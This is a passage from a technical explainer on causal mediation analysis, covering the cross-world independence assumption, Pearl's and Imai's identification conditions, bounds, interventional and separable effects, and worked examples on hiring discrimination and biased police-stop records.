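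The four applicants described earlier show that these experiments are not enough without cross-world independence. The experiments would find a controlled direct effect of −0.75 when everyone is qualified and zero when nobody is, and that 75% of the applicants would be qualified as men. Theorem 1's expression would then give −0.75 × 0.75 = −0.5625, but the true NDE is −0.50. The error arises because the employer makes an exception for applicant 1, who would be qualified as a man. Among the three applicants who would be qualified as men, two would lose the job by being women, compared with three of all four applicants when everyone is qualified. M(x0) therefore carries information about how the employer would treat a qualified woman, which violates cross-world independence.

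Theorem 2 covers observational data. It keeps cross-world independence and also requires that, within each level of the covariates, the data identify the distribution of Y(x, m) and the distribution of M(x0). Adjusting for C, as in lines 4 and 5, is one way to meet these requirements, but the theorem allows any valid method.

Corollary 2 applies to what Pearl calls Markovian models, in which no variable affects itself through a loop and the background factors of different variables are independent. When the model includes every direct cause of Y and all of them other than X are in M, the formula is

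NDE = Σs Σm {E[Y | x1, m] − E[Y | x0, m]} P(m | x0, s) P(s)

Here S is any set of covariates sufficient to remove confounding between X and M. It appears only in the weights, because X and M include all the direct causes of Y. In such models the average NDE is always identifiable from observational data. If X and M are not confounded either, the formula reduces to the version without covariates.

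Pearl also provides a way to check cross-world independence on a causal diagram:

1. Choose covariates C that neither X nor M affects.
2. Delete every arrow that starts at X or M.
3. Check that C blocks every remaining path between M and Y.

A path is any chain of arrows, whichever way they point. C blocks a path if it includes a common cause or an intermediate step on that path. A collider, which is a variable that two arrows on the path point to, blocks the path unless C includes the collider or something it affects. In the hiring example, deleting the arrows from sex and qualifications leaves the path qualifications ← ambition → decision, so the test succeeds if and only if C includes ambition.

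This works because, once X and M are set, Y(x1, m) varies only with the other causes of Y, and M(x0) varies only with the other causes of M. If those other causes are independent given C, so are the two potential outcomes. The test therefore depends on accepting structural equations with independent background factors. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018) explain in *Graphical models for mediation analysis* that such equations already include the disputed assumption of cross-world independence.

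### Sequential ignorability

Many applied researchers justify the formula by a different set of assumptions. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, proved that a version of "sequential ignorability" is sufficient. It has two parts, which must hold for all values x, x′ and m:

1. Given C, X is independent of M(x) and Y(x′, m) together.
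2. Given X = x and the same C, M(x) is independent of Y(x′, m).

X is as good as random among people with the same covariates, and M is as good as random among people with the same covariates and the same X. Because x and x′ may differ, the condition on the mediator also contains a cross-world assumption. Pearl notes that this assumption may fail even if an experimenter randomises both X and M. *A First Course in Causal Inference* uses the same name for the absence of confounding between X and Y and between M and Y, and states cross-world independence separately, so readers may need to check which version a study means. Imai and colleagues acknowledged that their assumption may be too strong in many applications and proposed a sensitivity analysis to measure how much an unmeasured confounder could change the results.

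In 2014 Pearl argued that sequential ignorability is stricter than necessary. His own conditions also require covariates that X does not affect and that remove confounding between M and Y. But given those covariates, the researcher may use one set of additional covariates to identify the effect of X on M and another to identify the joint effect of X and M on Y. Pearl calls this "divide and conquer" and gives a diagram where it succeeds but no single set would.

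The school example can illustrate the same pattern. Suppose the school has records of pupils' reading skill and general knowledge, and that

- the programme favours good readers;
- involved parents improve their children's reading and also make them do more homework;
- general knowledge helps pupils pass the exam;
- good primary schools increase general knowledge and also steer pupils into the programme;
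- attending nursery improves both reading and general knowledge.

The school has no record of parents' involvement, primary schools or nursery attendance. A researcher must adjust for reading skill to find the programme's effect on homework, because good readers are more likely both to enter the programme and to have parents who insist on homework. She must adjust for general knowledge to find the joint effect of the programme and homework on exam results, because primary schools affect both enrolment and general knowledge. Each adjustment is sufficient to identify its own effect. Cross-world independence holds without adjusting for any covariates, since the unrecorded causes of homework are unrelated to the other causes of exam results.

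Adjusting for both covariates at once distorts the effect on homework. It opens this path:

programme ← primary school → general knowledge ← nursery → reading skill ← involved parents → homework

General knowledge and reading skill are both colliders on this path. Among pupils with the same reading skill and general knowledge, those in the programme are more likely to have attended a good primary school, which helps explain their general knowledge, so they are less likely to have attended nursery. Their reading skill is then more likely to come from involved parents, who also make them do more homework. The programme would therefore appear to increase homework even if it had no effect on it.

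No single set of the recorded covariates therefore satisfies sequential ignorability. Using reading skill alone leaves enrolment confounded with exam results, using general knowledge alone leaves it confounded with homework, and using both opens the path above. With r for reading skill and k for general knowledge, separate adjustments give the correct answer:

NDE = Σm {Σk (E[Y | x1, m, k] − E[Y | x0, m, k]) P(k)} × {Σr P(m | x0, r) P(r)}

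Pearl's conditions also allow methods other than adjustment. Suppose unrecorded factors influence both enrolment and homework, so adjusting for recorded covariates cannot remove the confounding. If the programme changes homework only by changing how important pupils think homework is, and a questionnaire records that belief, a researcher can estimate the effect of the programme on belief and the effect of belief on homework, then combine them. This requires that the unrecorded factors do not affect belief directly.

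Even Pearl's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Steen and Vansteelandt describe a case where an unrecorded common cause of the mediator and the outcome violates cross-world independence. The NDE is still identifiable if X is randomised and a recorded variable carries the whole effect of X on M and influences Y only through M. That variable can take the mediator's place in the formula. In the school example, pupils' belief in the importance of homework would replace homework itself.

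### The exchange between Pearl and Imai's group

*Psychological Methods* published Pearl's 2014 article with a comment by Imai, Keele, Dustin Tingley and Yamamoto and a reply by Pearl. Imai and his colleagues accepted that Pearl's conditions were weaker but argued that the difference would rarely matter in practice. They proved that the two sets of conditions are equivalent when X is randomised. In that case, the value of X someone received gives no information about their potential outcomes or covariates, so Pearl's condition on M and Y implies the corresponding part of sequential ignorability. They also answered Pearl's complaint that sequential ignorability needlessly required "pretreatment" covariates, replying that the standard meaning of the word is covariates that the treatment does not affect.

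For observational studies, Imai and his co-authors considered the case where X is as good as random given some covariates, and M is as good as random given X and a possibly different set of covariates. They proved that, if these assumptions hold in a suitably strong form, adjusting for all of the covariates also gives the right answer. They recommended adjusting for all of them because researchers seldom know which covariates confound which relationship, and leaving out a confounder causes bias.

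They agreed that adjusting for everything gives biased results in diagrams like Pearl's, but doubted that social scientists with many covariates often know enough to recognise such a diagram. Statistical tests can rule out some diagrams, though small samples and large numbers of tests make the results unreliable. They advised listing several plausible diagrams, estimating the effects under each, and reporting the range. Their software could already use different covariates for the mediator and the outcome.

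In his reply, Pearl welcomed the fact that the two approaches give identical formulas and accepted most of the comment's observations. He rejected the claim that irrelevant covariates do no harm as long as X and M are as good as random. He considered the claim circular, because the researcher's choice of covariates can affect whether X and M are as good as random. In his view, nobody can judge this without a diagram.

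His objection also applies to randomised trials. The equivalence proof shows that a set of covariates satisfying Pearl's conditions also satisfies sequential ignorability, but not that every set of pretreatment covariates does. Suppose a pupil's earlier school report depends on diligence, which affects homework, and on memory, which affects exam results. Suppose also that diligence and memory are unrelated. The report is then a collider, so adjusting for it creates confounding between homework and exam results, even though pupils were randomly assigned to the programme.

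## The assumption that no experiment can check

In Pearl's school example, cross-world independence concerns how much homework a pupil would do outside the programme and whether the same pupil would pass inside it with a given amount of homework, but no trial reveals both.

### What randomisation leaves out

When a trial randomises both the programme and homework, the experimenter sets each pupil's homework, so nobody learns how much the pupil would have chosen to do. Miles (2022) explains in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* that randomising the mediator hides the relationship between X and M, which is part of what the study is about.

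The average of Y(x1, M(x0)) depends on how often particular values of Y(x1, m) and M(x0) occur in the same people. Steen and Vansteelandt point out that neither experimental nor observational data carry any information about this. Suppose that 40 of 100 pupils would do more than three hours' homework outside the programme, and that 80 would pass if all 100 were in the programme and did that much. The 80 might include all of the 40 or only 20 of them, and randomised trials would give the same results either way.

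Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, recall Robins and Greenland's description of the trial that could check the assumption, a crossover trial without carryover effects. The experimenter observes each person under one condition, restores everything to its original state, and then observes the same person under the other. Such a trial is rarely possible, since a pupil cannot unlearn a year's lessons and a patient who has died cannot receive the other treatment.

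### Two causal models

Pearl's model implies cross-world independence because it treats the background factors UM and UY as independent. In 1986, James Robins had proposed a less restrictive model, the "finest fully randomized causally interpretable structured tree graph". Robins's model restricts only potential outcomes that belong to the same value of X, so an experiment could in principle check each restriction. Every model of Pearl's kind meets Robins's conditions, but the reverse is not true.

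| Pair of potential outcomes | Pearl's model with independent background factors | Robins's single-world model |
|---|---|---|
| M(x0) and Y(x0, m) | Independent | Independent |
| M(x1) and Y(x1, m) | Independent | Independent |
| M(x0) and Y(x1, m) | Independent | No restriction |

An invented hiring example shows how the models can differ. Half the men and half the women who apply are assertive, which shows in their covering letters but not in the investigator's records. Teachers encourage assertive boys, so 80% of assertive men have a degree, compared with 40% of other men. They don't encourage assertive girls in this way, so 40% of women have a degree whether or not they are assertive. The employer hires nobody without a degree. It makes offers to 60% of men with degrees, whatever their letters show. Among women with degrees, it makes offers to only 20% of those who are assertive and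 60% of those who are not.

Assertiveness does not confound the relationship between degrees and offers among men or among women, because it affects neither men's offers nor women's degrees. In the records, 60% of men have degrees. Among people with degrees, 60% of men and 40% of women get offers. Pearl's formula therefore gives an NDE of 0.60 × (0.40 − 0.60) = −0.12. An experiment that assigned degrees at random would produce the same offer rates and so support the same answer.

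The true NDE is worse for women. Among assertive applicants, 80% would have a degree as men, and the employer would make offers to 20% of those if it treated them as women, which is 16% of the group. Among the others, 40% would have a degree as men, and the employer would make offers to 60% of those if it treated them as women, which is 24%. The average is 20%, compared with an offer rate for men of 36%, so the NDE is −0.16. The formula misses a quarter of this effect because assertiveness makes applicants more likely to earn a degree as men and also makes the employer more likely to reject them as women.

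Andrews and Didelez call such a variable a "cross-world confounder" and give a medical example. X is knee replacement, M is walking speed and Y is quality of life. A gene damages the natural knee joint, so it slows only people who have not had the operation. In people who have had it, the gene causes bad scarring, which lowers their quality of life. No study has found a gene with all these properties, although research has linked walking speed and scarring to genetics. Andrews and Didelez concede that real cases of this kind are hard to imagine.

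### The objection and its limits

Robins and Richardson (2010) make this objection in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* with a case in which Robins's model is true and Pearl's is false. Anyone who assumed Pearl's model would wrongly believe that she could estimate the NDE, and no experiment on X, M and Y could refute her. In the hiring example, she would report −0.12, and the results of every experiment on sex and degrees would be consistent with that figure. Critics who follow Karl Popper's view of science conclude that a theory that makes such irrefutable predictions is not scientific.

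Robins and Richardson do not go that far. They note that many ordinary causal claims cannot be tested either, because the experiment would be unethical or impractical, or because its participants might differ from the population of interest. Even a completed experiment depends on the untestable assumption that the intervention changed only what it was meant to change.

Robins and Richardson connect the slogan of Pearl's side, "causation before manipulation", with the view that potential outcomes of different variables can be dependent only through common causes, which belong in the model. If that is right, judging cross-world independence is much like judging ordinary confounding, since in both cases the investigator asks whether an unrecorded variable affects both M and Y. Assertiveness affects degrees in one sex and offers in the other, so a complete causal diagram would include it, and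 Pearl's graphical test would require adjusting for it.

Cross-world confounding does resemble ordinary confounding, but it has no comparable remedy. An experimenter who randomises degrees rules out ordinary confounding of degrees with offers without knowing where it might have come from. An investigator has to think of a cross-world confounder herself, and to look for it among an unusual set of traits, those that affect the mediator under one value of X and the outcome under the other.

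Researchers still make the assumption while acknowledging the problem. *Semiparametric causal mediation analysis with high-dimensional mediators* (2026) lists it among the conditions for a new estimation method and says observed data cannot verify it. *Evaluating causal indirect effects when mediators are left-censored* (2026) calls it the hardest of its assumptions to justify, but studies natural effects because they are widely used as descriptive measures.

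### Bounds from the homework data

Without cross-world independence, the data still limit the NDE to a range. Take 100 pupils with the rates from Pearl's homework example. Outside the programme, 40 would do more than three hours' homework and 60 would do less. In the programme, 80 would pass if all 100 did more than three hours, and 40 would pass if they all did less. The NDE depends on how many would pass in the programme if each pupil did the homework she would have done outside it.

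1. Consider the 40 who would do more than three hours. With everyone in the programme doing that much, 20 of the 100 pupils would fail. If all 20 failures are among these 40, only 20 of the 40 pass. If none are, all 40 pass.
2. Consider the 60 who would do less. With everyone in the programme doing less, 40 of the 100 pupils would pass. If all 40 passes belong to the other group, none of the 60 pass. If they all belong to this group, 40 of the 60 pass.
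3. Add the two groups. Between 20 and 80 pupils pass, so E[Y(x1, M(x0))] lies between 0.20 and 0.80.
4. Subtract the pass rate outside the programme, which is 0.24. The NDE lies between −0.04 and 0.56.

| | Fewest passes | Cross-world independence | Most passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 pupils who would do more than three hours | 20 | 32 | 40 |
| 60 pupils who would do less | 0 | 24 | 40 |
| E[Y(x1, M(x0))] | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
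| NDE | −0.04 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

Robins and Richardson derived the general formula for a cause, mediator and outcome that each take the values 0 and 1. The lower bound on E[Y(x1, M(x0))] is

Σm max{0, P(m | x0) + E[Y | x1, m] − 1}

and the upper bound is

Σm min{P(m | x0), E[Y | x1, m]}

Subtracting E[Y | x0] from each gives the bounds on the NDE.

The range is too wide to settle the teachers' dispute. The programme's total effect is 0.46, and its direct effect could be larger than that or slightly negative. It can be negative even though both controlled direct effects are positive, because those are averages over all pupils at a fixed amount of homework. In the first column of the table, the 60 pupils who would do little homework outside the programme are exactly the ones who would fail inside it with little homework, and 12 of them would have passed outside it.

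A larger sample would not bring these bounds closer together, as it would the limits of a confidence interval. Andrews and Didelez recommend reporting them because the bounds separate what the data establish from what cross-world independence adds. They also note that some researchers prefer a sensitivity analysis, which uses prior knowledge to limit how badly the assumption might fail. The bounds narrow when nearly everyone would have the same mediator value under x0. If every man had a degree, the NDE would equal the controlled direct effect for applicants with degrees, and the bounds would coincide.

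In the HIV study in *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015), the bounds were wide and included the possibility of no indirect effect. An investigator unwilling to assume cross-world independence was "left with little to say".

In *Bounds for causal mediation effects*, Breum, Didelez and colleagues (2025) re-examined the formula. Robins and Richardson had called their bounds sharp, meaning that both limits are attainable. Breum and her colleagues derived the same bounds from the Fréchet inequalities, which limit how often events can coincide when only their separate frequencies are known. They confirmed that the true NDE cannot fall outside the bounds but warned that the sum of sharp limits is not always sharp. The first and last columns of the homework table describe possible populations, provided that pupils' homework in the programme and their results outside it are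 unrelated to the other potential outcomes. Both limits are therefore attainable for these data, and only a further assumption could narrow the range.

The new bounds in their paper are for two mediators in sequence. They also compared bounds that drop only cross-world independence with older ones that also allow unmeasured confounding between mediator and outcome. With one mediator, the older bounds are always at least as wide. With two mediators, either set can exclude values the other allows, so an investigator can use both and keep the overlap.

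### A weaker condition

Another response is to look for an assumption that is easier to believe. In *Estimation of Direct and Indirect Causal Effects in Longitudinal Studies*, van der Laan and Petersen (2004) proposed that the difference Y(x1, m) − Y(x0, m) is independent of M(x0), given C. This allows the outcome itself to depend on M(x0), as long as the direct effect at a fixed m does not. Pearl's formula for the NDE still follows, because the derivation uses only the average difference among people with M(x0) = m and the same covariates, which under this assumption equals the average among everyone with those covariates.

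The earlier scoring model with an interaction term satisfies the condition because, at m years' experience, being a woman changes every applicant's score by −10 + m points. This holds even if unrecorded ambition raises both experience and scores, although cross-world independence then fails. Robins had proposed a stricter condition, that each person's direct effect is the same at every value of the mediator. The scoring model violates it because the penalty shrinks with experience.

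The gain is limited. Ambition in this example is also an ordinary confounder, so learning the average of Y(x, m) would require an experiment that assigned experience. In van der Laan and Petersen's simplest model, removing the unmeasured confounding also makes cross-world independence hold. Their condition is also untestable, and it suits scores better than yes-or-no decisions. If the employer would reject an applicant as a man, she has no offer to lose by being a woman, so whatever affects her chances as a man probably also affects the size of the difference.

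### Drawing the mediator at random

Interventional effects change the quantity instead of the assumption. They replace each person's M(x0) with G(x0), a random draw from the distribution of M(x0) among people with the same covariates. The interventional direct effect is

E[Y(x1, G(x0))] − E[Y(x0, G(x0))]

In the school, a lottery would require 40% of pupils to do more than three hours' homework, whatever they would have chosen. The pass rate would be 0.56 in the programme and 0.24 outside it, so the effect would be 0.32. Identifying this effect requires no cross-world assumption, because the lottery makes homework independent of everything else about the pupil.

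The lottery's result matches Pearl's formula, but it measures a different quantity from the NDE. If the pupils were those in the first column of the bounds table, the NDE would be −0.04 and the lottery would still give 0.32. Robins and Richardson similarly objected that Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti had used the name "natural direct effect" for a different quantity, the randomised version.

Miles's criticism concerns the corresponding indirect effect, which keeps X at x1 and compares outcomes when the mediator is drawn from the distribution of M(x1) with outcomes when it is drawn from that of M(x0). He argues that any measure of mediation should be zero when X does not change anyone's outcome by changing their mediator. Suppose the programme raises half the pupils' homework above three hours, but homework has no effect on their results. For the other half, homework determines whether they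 pass, but the programme does not change how much they do. No pupil passes because the programme made her study more. Yet if the lottery does not depend on which half a pupil is in, switching to the programme's distribution of homework raises everyone's chance of doing more than three hours by 50 percentage points. That raises the pass rate by 50 points in the second half and by 25 points overall.

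Recording which half each pupil belongs to would correct the error here. Miles proves that the problem can persist when X affects a common cause of M and Y, even if the investigator records that cause and can identify the interventional effect. The spurious indirect effect can then come arbitrarily close to 25 points.

VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen had argued that such cases would be extremely unusual, because the people whose mediator responds to X would have to be entirely different from those whose outcome responds to the mediator. Miles replies that ruling out these cases takes an extra assumption, and that even with some overlap between the two groups, the interventional effect could be positive when nobody's own indirect effect is. Most of the assumptions he considers that would fix this problem also identify the natural indirect effect, which removes the main reason for replacing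 it with the interventional one.

### Splitting the cause

Pearl answered the charge of untestability with examples in which a practical experiment would measure the NDE. In Robins and Richardson's version, X is smoking, M is high blood pressure and Y is a heart attack. A manufacturer plans to sell cigarettes without nicotine, and researchers want to predict the rate of heart attacks among people who switch to them. They know that nicotine (N) affects the heart only through blood pressure and that the other components (O) do not affect blood pressure. Smokers of the new cigarettes would then have the same blood pressure as if they did not smoke, so their heart attack rate would be E[Y(x1, M(x0))].

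Robins and Richardson showed that this story makes cross-world assumptions unnecessary. If nothing confounds blood pressure with heart attacks, the rate with O = 1 and N = 0 is

Σm E[Y | O = 1, m] P(m | N = 0) = Σm E[Y | x1, m] P(m | x0)

The two sides are equal because every smoker in the existing data has been exposed to both components and every non-smoker to neither. The result is Pearl's formula, but anyone can now check it by giving people the new cigarettes. Researchers call the effects of such components separable effects. Breum and colleagues note that a trial with four groups, given both components, neither, only the first, or only the second, could in principle test the assumptions.

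The same story shows what a cross-world confounder is. Robins and Richardson imagine a natural substance in the body that lowers blood pressure by binding to certain receptors. Nicotine occupies all of these receptors, so the substance affects blood pressure only in people who take in no nicotine. It also damages the heart's arteries, but only where the other chemicals in smoke have produced a particular protein. It therefore affects only blood pressure in non-smokers and only the heart in ordinary smokers. In smokers of nicotine-free cigarettes, it affects both and becomes an ordinary confounder. Pearl's formula would mispredict their heart attack rate, and a trial of those cigarettes could expose the error.

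Some causes are hard to split. If nicotine acted on blood pressure and on the heart through the same type of receptor, removing nicotine would disable both paths. Robins and Richardson can keep the example only by imagining a chemically tagged nicotine and a microscopic cage that keeps it away from the receptors in the neck. Breum and colleagues face a similar difficulty with data on 530 infants from a peanut allergy trial. Of the infants who avoided peanuts, 13.7% became allergic, compared with 1.9% of those who ate them. They estimate that 6.6 percentage points of this difference bypass a measured antibody response. To interpret this as a separable effect, they have to suppose that eating peanuts has one component that acts only through the antibodies and another that acts only in other ways.

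### A marker for the missing mediator

Nabi and Benkeser keep the natural effect and ask what would make it a single-world quantity. Their answer is a susceptibility marker S, a baseline characteristic that X does not affect and that reveals what a person's mediator would be under x0. Let M be either 0 or 1. They require that people without the marker have M = 0 under either value of X, and that people with it have M = 1 under x0. Then S equals M(x0), and

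E[Y(x1, M(x0))] = Σs E[Y(x1, M = s) | S = s] P(S = s)

Each term on the right sets X and M to stated values within a group that exists before X acts, so none combines two worlds. In one of their examples, X is a vaccine, M is infection and Y is myocarditis, heart inflammation that can follow either the vaccine or infection. The marker indicates whether someone's exposure and susceptibility would lead to infection without the vaccine.

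These conditions imply that X can prevent M = 1 but never cause it. In the school example, M = 1 would have to mean doing little homework, since the programme makes that less common. The marker might be a dislike of study, provided that every pupil who has it does little homework outside the programme and every pupil who lacks it does a lot, whether in the programme or not. If the school recorded such a trait, it could check these patterns. Nabi and Benkeser do not claim that their conditions are plausible in most settings, and few traits predict behaviour without exceptions.

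### When the cause is sex or race

The marker is the least promising of these alternatives for discrimination. Sex must not affect it, but it must determine whether a person would have had a degree as a man. Parents' income might meet the first requirement but not the second. The method also requires that being a woman never helps anyone get a degree. Bounds can be used more widely because they require no new variable or intervention, but they may not reveal even the sign of the effect. In the example with assertive applicants, they run from −0.36 to 0.04, although the employer clearly treats women with degrees worse than men with degrees.

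Interventional and separable effects both correspond to experiments on that employer. An investigator could invent applications, randomly give 60% of them a degree, independently give half of them an assertive letter, and vary the applicant's sex. She would find the interventional effect of −0.12. Or she could take real men's applications and change only the stated sex. Of every 100, 40 would come from assertive men with degrees and 20 from other men with degrees. Treated as women, these two groups would receive 8 and 12 offers, or 20 in total instead of 36, which gives the true NDE of −0.16. The second experiment preserves the link between men's letters and their degrees, which the first one breaks.

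Changing the stated sex splits X into the sex that the employer perceives and the sex that shaped the applicant's education. The split is reasonable for a single decision based on written applications, because the employer's perception comes too late to affect the applicant's education. It is much less convincing for promotions, because a manager's perception of an employee's sex may influence which projects she gets, and therefore her experience. Perceived sex would then affect the mediator as well as the decision.

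Race raises a further difficulty because a name or photograph may convey class and background too. Cinelli and colleagues warn that causal effects and social constructs such as race are often hard to separate even conceptually. An investigator who can query a decision-making algorithm can at least enter a man's record with the sex changed and directly observe Y(x1, M(x0)) for him.

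## When confounding or selection defeats the formula

Most investigators cannot query the decision-maker and have only records of past decisions. To apply Pearl's formula, they need covariates that X does not affect and that remove all confounding between the mediator and the decision. They also need records of everyone the formula averages over. Hiring and policing data often lack one of these.

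### A hidden common cause

In the earlier example with ambition, the degree is a collider, because both sex and ambition affect it. Comparing only applicants with degrees therefore links sex to ambition, and through ambition to the decision, which is why an employer who ignored sex seemed to favour women. Pearl stresses that adjusting for a mediator only matches people with equal values of it and does not disable the paths running through it. No statistical test can detect the associations that this matching creates. The same problem may affect the analysis of graduate admissions at Berkeley, where the mediator is the applicant's choice of department.

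A hidden cause does less damage to the total effect. Let U be ambition when nobody has recorded it. The average outcome under x0 is

E[Y(x0)] = Σu Σm E[Y | x0, m, u] P(m | x0, u) P(u)

Both factors that involve X have the same value, x0, so the sum over u simply gives the offer rate among men. The nested counterfactual mixes the two values:

E[Y(x1, M(x0))] = Σu Σm E[Y | x1, m, u] P(m | x0, u) P(u)

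This requires knowing how ambition affects offers among women and, separately, degrees among men. Steen and Vansteelandt point out that no one can reduce the sum to recorded quantities because x1 and x0 conflict.

The sensitivity analysis of Imai, Keele and Yamamoto measures how strong an unmeasured common cause of the mediator and the outcome would have to be to overturn a result. In a linear model, it uses the correlation ρ between the background factors UM and UY, which is zero when there is no hidden confounding. The investigator recalculates the effects for other values of ρ and reports the value at which the effect of interest disappears.

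Suppose a regression of employers' scores on sex and experience gives women four points less than men with equal experience, and adds three points for each year. Women average two years less experience, UM has a standard deviation of three years, and the regression's errors have a standard deviation of eight points. If a hidden trait links UM and UY, each extra year of UM comes with an average of k extra points in UY, where

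k = (8/3) × ρ / √(1 − ρ²)

The regression wrongly attributes these k points to experience, so a year is really worth 3 − k points. It also compares each woman with men who have the same recorded experience. Since being a woman lowers experience by two years, her UM must be two years higher than theirs. That difference gives her 2k points unrelated to how the employer treats women. The direct effect is therefore −4 − 2k, and the indirect effect is −2 × (3 − k).

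| ρ | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| −0.60 | 0 | −10 |
| −0.28 | −2.4 | −7.6 |
| 0 | −4 | −6 |
| 0.28 | −5.6 | −4.4 |
| 0.60 | −8 | −2 |

Every row fits the records equally well and gives a total effect of −10. Ambition would raise both experience and scores, making ρ positive, so ignoring it would understate the discrimination. Explaining the discrimination away requires a trait that goes with more experience but lower scores, such as age if the employer prefers younger applicants. The trait would also need a strong influence on both. For example, a single trait produces a ρ of −0.6 if it accounts for 60% of the variance of each of UM and UY. The analysis cannot show whether such a trait exists, but an investigator who knows the employer may be able to judge.

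### A confounder that sex itself changes

Recording a confounder does not always help. Suppose each applicant takes a degree in civil or electrical engineering (L) and then does a work placement in one of those fields (M). Half the men and half the women choose civil engineering. In each group, 80% get a placement in the field of their degree. The employer hires exactly those applicants whose placement matches their degree. The investigator has recorded all of this and wants to know how much sex affects hiring other than through placements.

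The answer depends on what each applicant would have studied as a member of the other sex. Sex might have no influence on the choice of field, or it might always reverse the choice, so that every woman in civil engineering would have studied electrical engineering as a man, and every woman in electrical engineering would have studied civil.

| | Sex never changes the field | Sex always changes the field |
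|---|---|---|
| Men and women with civil degrees | 50% of each | 50% of each |
| Placements that match the degree | 80% | 80% |
| Offer rate for men and for women | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| E[Y(x1, M(x0))] | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| NDE | 0 | −0.60 |

If sex never changes the field of a person's degree, the placement a woman would have had as a man would match her actual degree 80% of the time, as her actual placement does. If sex always changes the field, a woman with a civil degree would have had an electrical degree as a man, and probably an electrical placement. If she is given that placement but keeps her actual degree, the two match only 20% of the time.

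The records are identical in the two cases, so no formula that uses only the records can give the right answer in both. Pearl's formula, with the degree as a covariate, gives zero. Experiments that assigned sex, degrees or placements at random to separate groups would not tell the cases apart either. Assuming independent background factors would not help, because they are independent in both cases. Pearl's result that models with independent background factors always identify the NDE does not apply here, because it requires the mediators M to include every direct cause of the decision other than X, and the investigator has left out the degree.

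Steen and Vansteelandt derive the general expression:

E[Y(x1, M(x0))] = Σ E[Y | x1, l, m] P(m | x0, l′) P(L(x1) = l, L(x0) = l′)

The sum runs over l, l′ and m. Its last factor is the proportion of people who would have the value l under x1 and l′ under x0, which nobody can observe. If a fraction q of the applicants would change field, the NDE is −0.6q. Since q can't be observed either, the NDE could lie anywhere between −0.6 and zero.

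Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Pearl called a variable like L a "recanting witness". To measure the direct effect, L has to take its value under x1 when it affects the decision and its value under x0 when it affects the placement, like a witness who changes their testimony.

An investigator can avoid the problem by counting L among the mediators. The formula becomes

Σl Σm {E[Y | x1, l, m] − E[Y | x0, l, m]} P(l, m | x0)

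which is zero in both cases, correctly, because this employer looks only at degrees and placements. But the quantity is now the effect of sex through neither degrees nor placements, and the path from sex through the degree to the decision has moved from the direct effect to the indirect one. That may be reasonable if the job requires a particular degree. If L were the number of children an applicant has, the same step would remove from the direct effect any penalty the employer imposes on mothers.

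### Records that begin with a police stop

Some records omit people because of how X has already affected them. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, examine this problem in studies of police violence. Their unit of analysis is an encounter, in which an officer sees a civilian. X is the civilian's race, with x0 for white and x1 for minority. M is 1 if the officer stops the civilian, and Y is 1 if the officer uses force. They interpret a change in X as replacing the civilian with someone of another race in the same circumstances. Police files contain only the encounters that led to a stop (M = 1).

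Suppose officers stop white civilians only for serious crimes but stop every minority civilian they see.

| | White civilians | Minority civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 100 | 100 |
| Stops for serious crimes | 20 | 20 |
| Other stops | 0 | 80 |
| Uses of force in stops for serious crimes | 10 | 12 |
| Uses of force in other stops | 0 | 8 |
| Force per recorded stop | 50% | 20% |
| Force per encounter | 10% | 20% |

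Minority civilians are twice as likely as white civilians to suffer force in an encounter, a total effect of 0.10, yet the police files seem to show a bias of 30 points against white civilians. If officers stopped minority civilians only when they would have stopped white ones, they would use force in 12 of every 100 encounters with minority civilians, so the NDE is 0.02. The other 0.08 comes from stops that only minority civilians face.

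Recording the seriousness of the crime would make the 20 serious stops in each group comparable. But in the other 80 stops of minority civilians, officers would not have stopped a white civilian and so would have used no force, and the files don't include encounters without a stop. Knox and colleagues show that the effect of race among stopped minority civilians equals the recorded difference plus a correction. The correction is the share of minority stops that officers would not have made if the civilian had been white, multiplied by the recorded rate of force against white civilians. In this example, the effect is −0.30 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.10, the correct answer.

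The correction depends on several assumptions:

- Officers report every stop in which they use force.
- They never stop a white civilian whom they would have ignored as a minority civilian.
- Force is at least as likely in encounters where officers would stop anyone as in those where they would stop only minority civilians.
- Given the recorded covariates, race is as good as random among encounters.

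Knox and colleagues applied their method to about five million stops by New York police between 2003 and 2013, which the economist Roland Fryer had analysed earlier. Ignoring bias in the stops implies that 10% of the force against Black and Hispanic civilians was discriminatory, while their estimate, which accounts for that bias, is 39%. For handcuffing, the number of people affected rises from about 10,000 to about 56,000. They took the share of discriminatory stops from earlier research and reported using 32% for Black civilians and 35% for Hispanic civilians. In a *Corrigendum* (2026), they explained that a coding error had applied 35% to both groups. Correcting it changed the figures slightly but not their conclusions.

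Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, warn against generalising from the effect of race among people whom police have stopped. That effect can have the opposite sign to both the direct and the indirect effect in the whole population. For example, suppose that 800 of 1,000 encounters involve white civilians and the rest involve minority civilians. In 30% of encounters with each group, officers would stop only a minority civilian, in 20% only a white one, and in the rest nobody. They use force on 20% of the minority civilians they stop and 10% of the white ones. Minority civilians are worse off at both stages. But police records contain 160 white stops and 60 minority stops, and none of these people would have been stopped as a member of the other group. Among them, being white therefore accounts for 16 uses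 of force and being a minority for 12, so on average race seems to work against white civilians. This case is excluded if we assume that officers never stop a white civilian whom they would not have stopped as a minority civilian.

Zhao and colleagues instead estimate how many times more likely force is for a minority civilian in any encounter. This ratio equals the ratio of force rates among recorded stops, multiplied by

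(minority stops / white stops) ÷ (minority encounters / white encounters)

For the 200 encounters in the table, the recorded ratio is 0.20/0.50 = 0.4 and the multiplier is (100/20) ÷ (100/100) = 5. Their product is the true ratio, 2. The method requires the racial make-up of encounters but not their number. In the New York data, the recorded ratio for Black and white civilians was 1.29, and the corrected estimates ranged from 13.6 to 32.3. These estimates are rough because Zhao and colleagues had no counts of encounters and used population and police-contact surveys instead, and because they did not adjust for the circumstances of each encounter. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) argues for using data on where people travel.

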